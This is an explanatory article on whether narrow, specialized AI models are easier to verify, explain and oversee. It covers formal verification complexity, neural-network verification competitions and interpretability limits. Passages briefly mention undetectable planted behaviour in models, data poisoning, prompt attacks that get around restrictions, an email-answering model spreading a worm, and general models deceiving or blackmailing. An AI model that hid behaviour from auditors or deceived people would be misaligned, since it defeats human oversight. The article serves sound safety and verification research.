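# Are narrow, specialized AI models easier to verify and oversee?

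## What the claim says and what "narrow" can mean

Narrow artificial intelligence is software that does one task or a small family of tasks, such as predicting how a protein folds or telling an aircraft which way to turn to avoid another. General-purpose AI, which powers chatbots such as ChatGPT, will attempt almost any task a user can describe. Many researchers, companies and regulators believe narrow AI is easier to keep safe because people can inspect it, prove things about it and catch its mistakes in use. Practical choices depend on whether they are right. A hospital that wants early warning of sepsis can buy a purpose-built predictor or use a general model, and a legislature can write stricter rules for one type of system than for the other.

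### The claim and its advocates

The strongest case for the claim starts from how people build narrow tools. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, make this argument about police software, such as face matching and predictions of reoffending. Developers have to define the task before they can train such a tool, and the definition settles what counts as a right answer. Training then reduces the gap between the model's outputs and a set of right answers, so it also gives developers an error rate. Auditors can break that rate down by ethnicity or age to see whether the tool fails some groups more often, and analysts can vary the inputs to see which ones change the score. Since the output is only a score or a match, it is fairly clear where the machine's part in a decision ends and the officer's begins. Relins and Birks add that narrow tools take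 so much time and expertise to build that few exist, and auditors can keep up with them. A general model has no task fixed in advance, so on their account it lacks these other advantages too.

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) suggests that narrow systems may have fewer dangerous capabilities and may be easier to understand from the inside and to verify. Its experiments concern how to make such models and leave open whether they are easier to verify. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, testified in February 2024 to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, which was studying a bill that included a proposed AI law (*Evidence Number 108*, 2024). He said that most uses in business, science and medicine call for a very specialized system, and that a general model cut down to specific questions becomes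 "much more innocuous" (transcript on openparliament.ca). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *The New York Times* that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, and Waymo's driving software won't deceive or blackmail anyone because their operating parameters are much narrower (*Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*).

El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, defend specialization at greater length. They complain that the European Union's AI Act restricts some specialized models more than general ones, as if a family doctor had more freedom to operate on an eye than an ophthalmologist. Their main argument for specialization comes from engineering. People manage complicated systems by dividing them into modules, each with a stated job, so that a team can test one module or prove it correct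 without thinking about the rest. (Eric Drexler's picture of advanced AI as a collection of services is similar.) Their example is SHA-256, a function that computes short fingerprints of data. It does one thing, cryptographers have studied it for decades, and much other software relies on it.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also answer the usual arguments for generality. Overspecialized work bores and injures people, but they see no reason to think software suffers from it. A firm may gain by owning its whole supply chain, though its customers then share its failures. The statistical argument, known as Stein's paradox, is harder to dismiss. When estimating three or more averages, pooling the data can help even if the subjects are unrelated. There is a combined estimator whose expected total squared error is never higher than that of separate estimates, and is lower for some true values. El-Mhamdi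 and colleagues reply that pooling takes more computation, and that the theorem assumes all the data is safe to learn from. Someone who plants false records in one part of a pool can bias what the model learns about the other parts.

### Reasons for doubt

Stein's paradox fits what developers see in practice. Michaud and colleagues observe that the most competent system in any domain today is a general one. The best models at mathematics and code, for example, can also answer questions about Roman history and recipes. Someone who insists on a narrow model may therefore get a weaker one, which makes more mistakes for people to catch. Michaud and colleagues' experiments on an artificial task also suggest that narrow training may not work well for some skills.

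They also observe that most "domain-specific" models are general models that developers have fine-tuned, meaning trained further on examples of one task. Bengio, Relins and Birks all favor narrow systems, but they disagree about what specializing a general model achieves. Bengio expects it to remove most of the danger. Relins and Birks hold that open-ended output, learned bias and fluent rationalization are properties of the underlying model and persist in every tool that contains it, including tools that look purpose-built. The disagreement depends on whether further training removes abilities from a model or only hides them.

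Relins and Birks, who write about criminal justice, concede that narrow AI has done badly in that field. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool from the health-software company Epic that was built only to predict sepsis. It seemed accurate in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor blame complex models with an unrestricted list of inputs. They also report that in about 50 kinds of consequential prediction about people, most applications still use simple, interpretable statistics. This supports preferring simple models, but a model built for one task can still be complex.

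A small model is not necessarily safer either, according to Todd Bailey, general counsel of Scale AI, who appeared before the same Canadian committee as an individual. He called the focus on general-purpose technology "a little bit misguided" because smaller language models can produce some of the same harms and perhaps worse ones (transcript on openparliament.ca). He gave no examples in that answer.

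### Networks, layers and parameters

Most of the systems in this dispute are neural networks, and a network is a calculation in stages. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, give the standard description. Numbers enter at an input layer. Each later layer consists of nodes, and each node multiplies the values from the layer before by a set of weights, adds a constant called a bias, and usually passes the sum through a simple function. The commonest choice is the ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). For a whole layer this reads

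V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i),

where V_{i−1} holds the previous layer's values, W_i the weights and B_i the biases. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Nobody writes them by hand; a training procedure adjusts them until the outputs come close to the examples.

One network in *Reluplex* has a single input x, two ReLU nodes and one output. Its output is max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which always equals x, as a reader can check from its four weights. The collision-avoidance networks in the same paper are too large to check this way. They belong to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes each network as having five inputs (distance, two angles and two speeds), six layers of 50 nodes, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. That makes 250 weights into the first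 hidden layer, 2,500 into each of the next five, 250 into the output and 305 biases, or 13,305 parameters. The full prototype switches between 45 such networks.

### Five things that "narrow" can mean

Common definitions of narrow AI include none of this. In *The myth of the monolith*, Kerry and Mishra (2025) call an AI narrow if its makers built it for a defined set of tasks, and give AlphaFold as the example. El-Mhamdi and colleagues count the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform, and note that a system specialized in this sense may contain trillions of parameters. The count also depends on who describes the tasks. The task of a language model that translates posts on a social network could be described as "social media", "translation" or "predicting the next word". Marcus's two examples also differ, since AlphaFold returns a prediction and stops, while Waymo's software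 steers a car through open streets. The word "narrow" can therefore refer to at least five properties.

A model with fewer parameters has less to inspect, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that it is also easier to secure. The leading technique for keeping training data private adds noise to every parameter, so the damage grows with the number of parameters. The leading defenses against planted data look for outliers, but in a model with many parameters, honest data is so scattered that an attacker can easily hide planted data among it. These arguments are about size, however, and by the paper's own definition a specialized system can be enormous.

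Narrow training data is easier to clean because a false or private record stands out more among similar records than in a web crawl. But a model trained on such data may fail outside the setting the data came from. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call this hypertelia, a term from biology for the overgrowth of a useful organ until it hampers the animal.

A model with a small input space can be checked exhaustively. Bak and Tran describe a method that rounds every input to a grid and runs the network on each grid point. Five inputs with a hundred steps each require 10 billion runs, which graphics chips can handle. The guarantee applies to the system with rounded inputs. The method works for networks of any size, so a large network with few inputs could be easier to check than a small one that reads text. Allowing longer inputs to a language model also gives an attacker more room to write a prompt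 that gets around its restrictions.

A precise specification states what the system must do or avoid. For ACAS Xu, Bak and Tran specify in one line that the aircraft must never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with zero seconds left until they lose vertical separation. Many narrow tasks have no such specification. A formal specification is a program that checks whether another program complies, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a conjecture that for many tasks the shortest such program would exceed a million lines. For content moderation, people do not even agree on what the specification should contain. El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose specifying who decides and how, as a constitution does for laws.

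A model with little authority to act can do less damage when it makes a mistake. A model that only has to answer questions needs no access to the internet, the file system or the webcam, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues would deny it all three. They admit that output alone can do harm if the next program or person acts on it unchecked. For example, attackers can use a language model that answers email automatically to spread a worm. A model's authority is also separate from its size. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that one pass through a language model is a bounded computation, but that a finite model with an external memory can compute anything a computer can. It concludes that no general procedure can decide whether the combination is safe. For strictly finite systems, the paper calls this problem intractable rather than impossible.

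Four systems show how differently these properties combine.

| | Collision-avoidance network | AlphaFold 2 | 7-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned for one job | Frontier general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | About 13,300 | Roughly 100 million | 7 billion | Often undisclosed; far more than 7 billion |
| Training data | One table of turn advisories | Protein sequences and structures | Broad text, then examples of the job | Broad text, code and often images |
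| Input space | Five numbers in fixed ranges | Amino-acid sequences | Any text up to a length limit | Any text, often images and files |
| Specification | Precise, for avoiding collisions | Clear target (the real structure), no formula for it | As precise as the job allows | None for the whole range of use |
| Authority | Issues turn commands to an aircraft | None beyond its prediction | Whatever its operator connects | Often tools, memory and accounts |

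Only the collision-avoidance network is narrow on the first four rows, and it has more direct authority than AlphaFold. AlphaFold's inputs are all proteins, but the number of possible inputs is still very large. A chain of 300 amino acids alone has 20^300 possible sequences, or about 10^390. The fine-tuned language model is more like the frontier model than either of the others. It is smaller and its last stage of training is narrow, but it still accepts free text, and its authority depends on whoever installs it.

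### Explaining, proving and supervising

"Easier to verify and oversee" also covers several tasks. Explaining a model, or interpretability, means working out how its internal parts produce its outputs. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a network has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Supervising a model means noticing and correcting what it does in use. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, distinguish verification from control in a similar way, but they use "verification" more loosely, for any justification that a system meets its specification.

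Understanding how a model works does not automatically yield a proof of how well it performs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers, the type of network behind language models, whose only task was to output the largest of K numbers. They used their understanding of the mechanism to devise 102 strategies for proving a lower bound on accuracy. Better understanding gave tighter bounds. But a human-readable explanation leaves small, patternless errors that a proof has to allow for, and these errors compound. Gross and colleagues identify this as a key obstacle, even in networks with such a simple task.

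A proof about a network's behavior need not explain how the network works. Katz and colleagues proved that certain ACAS Xu networks never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close enough and on a collision course, yet they describe the structure of large networks as incomprehensible to humans. These proofs also don't establish that the aircraft are safe, because they cover a single decision, and the system makes a new one every second while both aircraft move. Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions and found cases in which the prototype lets the aircraft collide, even assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience and an intruder that flies straight. Proofs that cover both the repeated decisions and the aircraft's motion are possible, at least for close relatives of the prototype. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites earlier proofs of this kind for open-source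 versions of the collision-avoidance networks.

People can also supervise a model without being able to explain it or prove anything about it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives protein folding and mathematical proofs as examples, because a scientist can check the answer without knowing how the model reached it. However, each check covers only one answer, and it has to be available before anyone relies on that answer. The paper's counterexample is thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term effects.

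## What complexity theory says about small networks

To prove something about a network, a computer has to determine whether any input within stated limits produces a forbidden output. Complexity theory studies how quickly the work of answering such questions grows as the problems get larger. In 2017 Katz and colleagues argued that this question is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Here the evidence is a bad input, which anyone can check by running the network on it. An NP-complete problem is as hard as any problem in NP, because a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved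 it.

A "no" answer, the one a safety engineer hopes for, is harder to prove because no single input can show that bad inputs don't exist. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) show that confirming a property for all inputs is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete. Unless NP and coNP are the same class, which few experts expect, some networks that satisfy their specification have no short proof of it.

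### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

The argument for hardness starts from 3-SAT, a problem known to be NP-complete. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as (a or not-b or c), each joining three variables or their negations. Solving it means choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause is true.

Write true as 1 and false as 0, so that not-b becomes 1 − b. The example clause fails in only one case, when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. Now consider a single ReLU that computes

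ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c).

When the clause fails, the sum inside the ReLU is 1 − 0 − 0 − 0, so the ReLU outputs 1. Otherwise, at least one of the three subtracted terms is 1, so the sum is zero or negative and the ReLU outputs 0. A hidden layer with one such ReLU per clause, followed by an output that adds them up, therefore counts the failed clauses. The puzzle has a solution if some choice of zeros and ones brings the count to 0.

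But the network also accepts fractions. If every input is ½, each subtracted term is ½, the sum inside every ReLU is 1 − 3/2 = −½, and the count is 0. That input would appear to solve every puzzle, including those with no solution. The limits on the inputs can't rule it out because they are linear inequalities, which can confine a number to the range from 0 to 1 but not to the values 0 and 1 alone. The network needs some extra ReLUs to exclude the fractions.

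Katz and colleagues added ReLUs for this purpose, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that the added part accepts every number between 0 and 1. They don't doubt the theorem, and they repaired its proof. In one version of their repair, each input x feeds two more ReLUs, which compute

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½).

This is the distance between x and ½. Within the allowed range, it reaches ½ only when x is 0 or 1. The network adds up these distances and subtracts the number of failed clauses. With n variables, the output equals n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and no clause fails, so determining whether the output can equal n/2 also determines whether the puzzle has a solution. For m clauses, the network needs one hidden layer of 2n + m ReLUs and a single output. A puzzle with four variables and three clauses takes 11 ReLUs.

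### The worst case and trained networks

NP-completeness concerns the hardest problems in a family as the problems grow without limit. If P ≠ NP, as is usually believed, no method will be fast on every ReLU network, but a particular network may still be easy to verify. Training isn't designed to encode logic puzzles, and Katz and colleagues found that their program could ignore many of the ReLUs in the collision-avoidance networks, which cut the search by a factor of ten or more. Their original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports a limit of about two minutes for each question about the same networks. The competition also includes 3-SAT puzzles converted into one-layer networks. The organizers know the answers in advance, so they can use these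 puzzles to catch faulty verifiers.

Someone can also create a hard case deliberately. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they can hide behavior in even a simple model so that no inspection can efficiently detect it.

Sälzer and Lange show that making a network smaller makes it easier to verify if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound. Each ReLU is either on or off, depending on whether its input is positive. Once a program has guessed which ones are on, the remaining problem is linear, and computers solve linear problems quickly. With k ReLUs there are 2^k combinations to try. Ten ReLUs give 1,024, which a computer can check easily, but the 300 ReLUs in one collision-avoidance network give about 2 × 10^90. Trying every combination therefore works for a few dozen ReLUs at most, and most networks that engineers call small have far more.

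The number of inputs matters too. A puzzle with a hundred variables needs a network with a hundred inputs, so harder examples have more inputs. When a network has only a few inputs, most on/off combinations of its ReLUs can never occur. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU switches on or off at a flat boundary through the input space. Three hundred such boundaries divide a five-dimensional space into at most about 20 billion regions, far fewer than the roughly 10^90 on/off combinations of 300 ReLUs. The collision-avoidance networks have six hidden layers, so this exact count doesn't apply to them, but having few inputs limits deeper networks in a similar way.

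### Checking a model from the outside

All of this assumes that the verifier can read the weights. An auditor who can only send inputs to a model and look at the answers has a harder task. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) state in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that if such an auditor must never approve a model that breaks the rule, the number of queries needed grows, in the worst case, in proportion to the number of possible inputs.

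Suppose the checker approves a model after trying every input but one. A second model could give the same answers on all those inputs and break the rule on the one the checker skipped. The checker would approve the second model too.

A model that reads a 16-digit number has 10^16 possible inputs. Trying them all at a million queries a second would take about 317 years on one machine, or four months on a thousand, which is expensive but conceivable. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a prompt of 100 tokens has 50,000^100 possible inputs, or about 10^470, which is too many to try with any amount of hardware. The number of parameters doesn't affect the count, as with the grid check of the collision-avoidance networks.

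Auditors can get around the limit in two ways, but both weaken or narrow the claim. The first is to test a random sample of inputs. If three million random inputs produce no failures, an auditor can be about 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than one in a million inputs drawn the same way. This does not show that failures never happen, and an attacker won't choose inputs at random. The second is to use structure in the inputs. Agarwal and colleagues point out that claims about every permitted input become tractable when a logical rule describes those inputs and a verifier can treat many of them as one case. They propose approximating a restricted kind of transformer by a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states and a number attached to each step, because algorithms for analyzing such machines already exist. Any guarantee then applies to the original model only to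 the extent that the approximation is accurate.

### Explaining single decisions

Someone refused a loan probably wants to know why, or what they would have to change, rather than a theorem about all possible applicants. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard such questions are to answer for decision diagrams, linear models and multilayer ReLU networks, all with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no answer. Decision diagrams generalize decision trees, which test one feature after another until they reach an answer. Linear models add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold.

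| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse the answer? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these features alone settle the answer? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of features that settles it? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many cases get a yes? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

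Experts believe the class Σ₂ᵖ is harder than NP, and that its hardest problems would still require a search even if a computer could solve any NP problem in one step. They believe #P, the counting version of NP, where the task is to count the solutions, is harder still.

The question about the smallest change shows why the models differ. In a decision tree, a program can visit every endpoint with the opposite answer, count how many of the applicant's features would have to change to reach it, and keep the lowest count. In a linear model, it can rank the features by how far changing each one would move the total toward the threshold, then change them in that order. Neither method works on a multilayer network, because such a network can encode a logic puzzle.

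These results support the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to explain than neural networks, except that counting is as hard for a linear model as for a multilayer network. For example, a bank with a linear scoring formula could explain any single refusal efficiently but have no efficient way to calculate exactly what share of all possible applicants in a given income bracket it would accept. Neither trees nor linear models are easier to explain in every case, since each is easier on one of the questions.

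Most definitions of interpretability tie it to human understanding, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim that complexity is the right measure of it. A decision tree with a million branches does well in the table, but nobody could read it. Size matters a great deal to a human reader, even when a computer can quickly answer every question about the tree.

*Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) extends this approach to explanations restricted to the kind of inputs a model normally receives, and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) extends it to ensembles, which combine the answers of several models. Ensembles can be harder to analyze than their members. A decision tree with three tests, which a person can read at a glance, can check one clause of a 3-SAT puzzle. If an ensemble has one such tree for each clause and answers yes only when all of them do, finding an input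 it accepts means solving the whole puzzle.

### Finding circuits

Explaining a network from the inside often begins with a search for a circuit, a subset of its parts that is enough to produce one behavior. A network with 300 hidden nodes has 2^300 subsets of them, too many to try. Checking even one candidate can be hard, because a circuit that fully accounts for the behavior must match the whole network on every input.

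The logic puzzles show how hard it is to confirm that a circuit matches a network. A puzzle network that receives only zeros and ones can be adjusted to output 1 for a solution and 0 for anything else. The simplest candidate circuit has no parts and always outputs 0. It matches the network if and only if the puzzle has no solution, so confirming the match is as hard as proving that the puzzle can't be solved.

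In practice, researchers look for circuits using heuristics, which often work but come with no guarantee. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analyze the underlying search problems because many proposed uses of neural networks depend on circuit discovery being feasible. An earlier talk by Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, addressed the broader project of understanding a cognitive system through its circuitry. They proved that this task remains hard even when many practical obstacles are removed. They also proved that it is inapproximable, which matters because people naturally settle for a rough answer when an exact one is out of reach.

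These are also worst-case results, so success is still possible on particular networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. A researcher can also look for a circuit that only has to match the network on a chosen list of inputs. Checking this takes much less computation, but the explanation covers only those inputs.

### Size and type of model

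These results give someone designing a model to be checked more reason to cut the number of inputs or choose a simpler type of model than to cut parameters. Bollig notes that a network without ReLUs or other nonlinear functions, whatever its size, poses only a linear programming problem, which computers can solve in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange show that verification remains NP-hard even when every weight and bias takes one of just three values (one negative, one positive and zero), so storing a network in a cruder, more compact form does not by itself make the problem easy.

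Depth has a subtler effect. Verification is already NP-hard with one hidden layer, and the standard complexity classes don't separate shallow networks from deep ones on the explanation questions that Barceló and colleagues studied. They had to use parameterized complexity, a finer scale that tracks how difficulty depends on a chosen feature of the problem, to show that some of these questions are harder for deeper networks.

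Given enough time, an algorithm can always determine whether a ReLU network meets a specification that uses only linear arithmetic and logic. For networks that also use smooth functions such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, Bollig explains that whether such an algorithm exists depends on an open problem about the exponential function that goes back to the logician Alfred Tarski. For recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step of a sequence to the next, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the network accepts at least one sequence.

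## Formal verification in practice

Worst-case results don't establish how hard it is to verify the networks people actually train. Current verifiers can prove or disprove many properties of those networks within seconds, mostly by combining two techniques. Bound propagation estimates the range of every value inside the network, and branch-and-bound splits the problem into easier cases when the estimate is too rough.

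### Bounding and splitting

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which can be anything from 0 to 1. It has two ReLUs and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), y = h1 + h2.

Suppose the specification requires that y never exceed 1.5. The simplest bound propagation computes a lower and upper bound for each node. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h1 lies between 0 and 1. The same goes for h2, so y is at most 2. This doesn't prove the property, but it doesn't refute it either, since no input produces an output of 2. The calculation allows h1 and h2 to both be 1, although one of them is always 0.

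Branch-and-bound now splits the problem into two cases according to which input is larger. If x1 is at least x2, then x2 − x1 is zero or negative, so h2 is 0 and y equals h1, which is at most 1. If x2 is larger, then h1 is 0 and y equals h2, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the proof that y stays below 1.5 is complete.

Every split can double the number of cases, so in the worst case the verifier still has to check all 2^n on/off combinations of the n ReLUs whose inputs could have either sign. For example, a larger network could consist of ten copies of the small network, each with its own pair of inputs, with their outputs added together. The true maximum of the total is 10. Interval bounds give each copy a maximum of 2 until the verifier splits it and 1 afterwards, so proving that the total never exceeds 10 means splitting all ten copies in every combination.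 This produces 1,024 cases for ten copies and would produce more than a billion for thirty.

Better bounds can avoid this. Instead of a fixed maximum for each ReLU, a verifier can use a straight line that depends on the inputs. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. In the small network this gives

h1 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (x2 − x1 + 1)/2.

When the verifier adds these up, the inputs cancel and y is at most 1, without any splitting. Thirty copies would also take a single pass. The lines are still too loose in places. Where x1 equals x2, for example, the true output is 0 but the bound allows 1. In a deep network this looseness accumulates across layers, and the verifier still has to split. Kaulen and colleagues report that the best tools have converged on this combination of linear bounds and splitting, which they run on graphics chips.

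### The verification competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The 2025 edition had 25 benchmarks, each a set of related questions. A question consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing if it runs out of time, but it loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Sixteen benchmarks formed the regular track because at least half the teams voted for them, and the other nine formed an extended track. Seven tools competed on rented machines of equal cost.

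The winner, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team led at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It solved 2,575 of the roughly 2,700 questions in the regular track, finding 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. It answered every question in 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and all the questions it missed were about image classifiers. Much of its total comes from one benchmark, which has 1,080 questions about two sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters each.

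Verifying the collision-avoidance networks has become routine, although Katz and colleagues' program failed on some of them in 2017. Three tools answered all 186 questions about the networks, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to 47. These figures date from July 2025, and the tools may have improved since. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) schedules the next edition's results for July 24–25, 2026, in Lisbon.

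### Size and difficulty

The networks in the benchmarks range from a few hundred parameters to more than a hundred million, so comparing them gives some idea of whether small networks are easier to verify.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller (Lyapunov) | 275 | 6 | The drone settles into a stable state | 80 of 80 |
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | 30 | Reworded sentences keep their label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
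| Collision avoidance | About 13,000 | 5 | Rules about advisories over ranges of positions and speeds | 186 of 186 |
| Simplified vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Slight changes to an image don't change its label | 125 of 200 |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | The generated image shows a vehicle at the requested distance | 21 of 21 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | Changes to one or more pixels don't change the label | 18 of 18 |

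Parameter counts don't predict these results. VGG-16 has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the winner solved every question about it and only 62.5% of those about the transformers. The choice of questions is part of the reason. The transformer benchmark excludes questions that a basic method could prove or for which a standard attack found a counterexample, while the VGG-16 questions include some in which only a single pixel value may change. Transformers also contain operations, such as the multiplications in attention, that are harder to bound with straight lines than a ReLU. The benchmark already uses shallow, narrow transformers to give verifiers a chance of succeeding, and these networks label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

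The number of inputs is a better guide to difficulty than the number of parameters. One benchmark contains networks of up to 67 million parameters with two inputs, and five of the seven tools solved all of its questions. The breadth of the property also matters. Another benchmark has networks of only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and at most six inputs, but it requires a safety property to hold in every possible state of a control system instead of near a few chosen states. The winner solved all 12 questions, while PyRAT solved eight and NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, solved three. PyRAT finished third overall and solved every question about the far larger image generators.

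Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its ReLUs can switch on or off. On a benchmark made with it, partly from the collision-avoidance networks, the winner solved 78% of the questions and PyRAT solved 35%. Difficulty can also depend on the answer. Among the logic puzzles that organizers convert into networks, PyRAT found a solution to all 50 solvable puzzles but proved only 9 of the 50 unsolvable ones unsolvable.

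The 275-parameter drone controller is hard to verify because of the property being checked. A Lyapunov function assigns each state of a system a number that behaves like energy. If the number falls whenever the controller acts, the system must eventually settle. The verifier has to prove that the number falls throughout whole regions of positions and speeds. The only tool with a listed result is α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed the benchmark.

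### Wrong proofs and rounding errors

Running the network once can expose a false counterexample but not a false proof, and some tools in the competition reported false proofs. The official scoring counted 55 wrong answers from SobolBox in the regular track, 5 from NeuralSAT and 2 from CORA. SobolBox samples inputs, and its developer says its positive verdicts are unsound, but NeuralSAT and CORA are meant to produce real proofs.

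The official count was also too low. All 50 questions in one benchmark have a hidden counterexample, but CORA reported proofs for 18 of them and NeuralSAT for 12, and both received points. On a set of 200 questions about image classifiers, NNV reported 190 proofs and took first place, while α,β-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19 questions.

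Rounding causes some of the confusion. The organizers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but satisfied it on another. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions, which varies between chips. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, because the format can't represent the next whole number. Computing 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 from left to right therefore gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. If a property holds only by a tiny margin, a network can violate it on a particular chip despite a valid proof that assumes exact arithmetic.

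Kaulen and colleagues scored the competition a second time, accepting counterexamples that came within a millionth of a violation. Wrong answers rose to 437 for SobolBox, 20 for CORA, 19 for NNV, 17 for NeuralSAT and 2 for PyRAT. NNV dropped from first place to last on the image classifiers. The winner had no wrong answers under either rule. In the longer term, the organizers want each tool to produce a certificate that a separate program can check, so that nobody has to trust the tool itself.

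### Networks inside control loops

Most VNN-COMP questions concern a single decision, but a controller's actions affect its next input. To prove that such a system is safe, a verifier takes the set of possible starting states and computes a set containing every command the network could give. It then uses the equations of motion to compute a set containing every state that could follow, and repeats the process for each time step. Each computed set is slightly too large, and the excess carries over into the next step.

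*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual comparison of tools for this problem. Four tools attempted the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025. One, JuliaReach, became two to four times faster on several benchmarks, but what the tools could prove or refute hardly changed. The networks are small by VNN-COMP's standards, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs.

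One benchmark is still unsolved. For 40 seconds, a spacecraft approaching another must keep its speed under a limit that depends on the distance between them. The controller has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Simulated approaches look safe, but CORA's enclosure of the possible states grows too large to be useful, and JuliaReach can complete a proof for only half the range of starting speeds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which is nonlinear, and consider both the controller and the spacecraft's motion fairly simple.

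Another benchmark involves a system related to the one that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. It uses nine networks, each with three inputs and 100 ReLUs. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically over ten one-second steps, starting from one of four rates of descent. If the pilot always chooses the middle of the accelerations that fit the advice, the system meets this requirement at the two slower rates but not at the two faster ones. If the pilot always makes the worst choice, only the slowest rate is safe. The networks were easy to verify, with each analysis taking less than half a second, but the system failed in most cases.

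Developers can make a network much easier to verify without making it smaller. The clearest evidence comes from two controllers that steer a robot around an obstacle, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Researchers trained the first in the ordinary way, on individual states, and the second on whole sets of nearby states, which teaches it to respond smoothly. The verification tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. CROWN-Reach, a relative of α,β-CROWN, took 135 and 22 seconds, and JuliaReach could verify only the second.

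### Building networks that can be verified

Developers can go further and skip training altogether. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 networks whose weights were written by a language model from Anthropic's Claude family. The model received a plain-language specification and a fixed architecture, and wrote a short Python program that set every weight without using training data. The networks did jobs such as checking card numbers, finding the day of the week and deciding whether a chess king is in check.

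Twelve of the 15 networks are certified to be exact on every input in a stated domain. A thirteenth calculates income tax to within $1.90, and the other two interpret noisy signals, for which no exact answer exists. One of the twelve, the day-of-week network, first needed a correction because the model had supplied a wrong constant from memory, which put every answer off by a day. Each certificate took about a minute or less to compute.

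A proof can cover far more inputs than anyone could test. There are 10^16 possible 16-digit numbers, but the standard checksum adds up 16 values from 0 to 9, so only 145 totals are possible. A verifier that can read the card-number network's weights can confirm that the network's output depends only on this total, and then check all 145. This took a tenth of a second for a network with 31,298 weights. The proof for the Sudoku network, which has nearly six times as many weights, covers all 9^81 ways of filling a grid. It took less than a second because most of the weights are zero and the rest follow a regular pattern.

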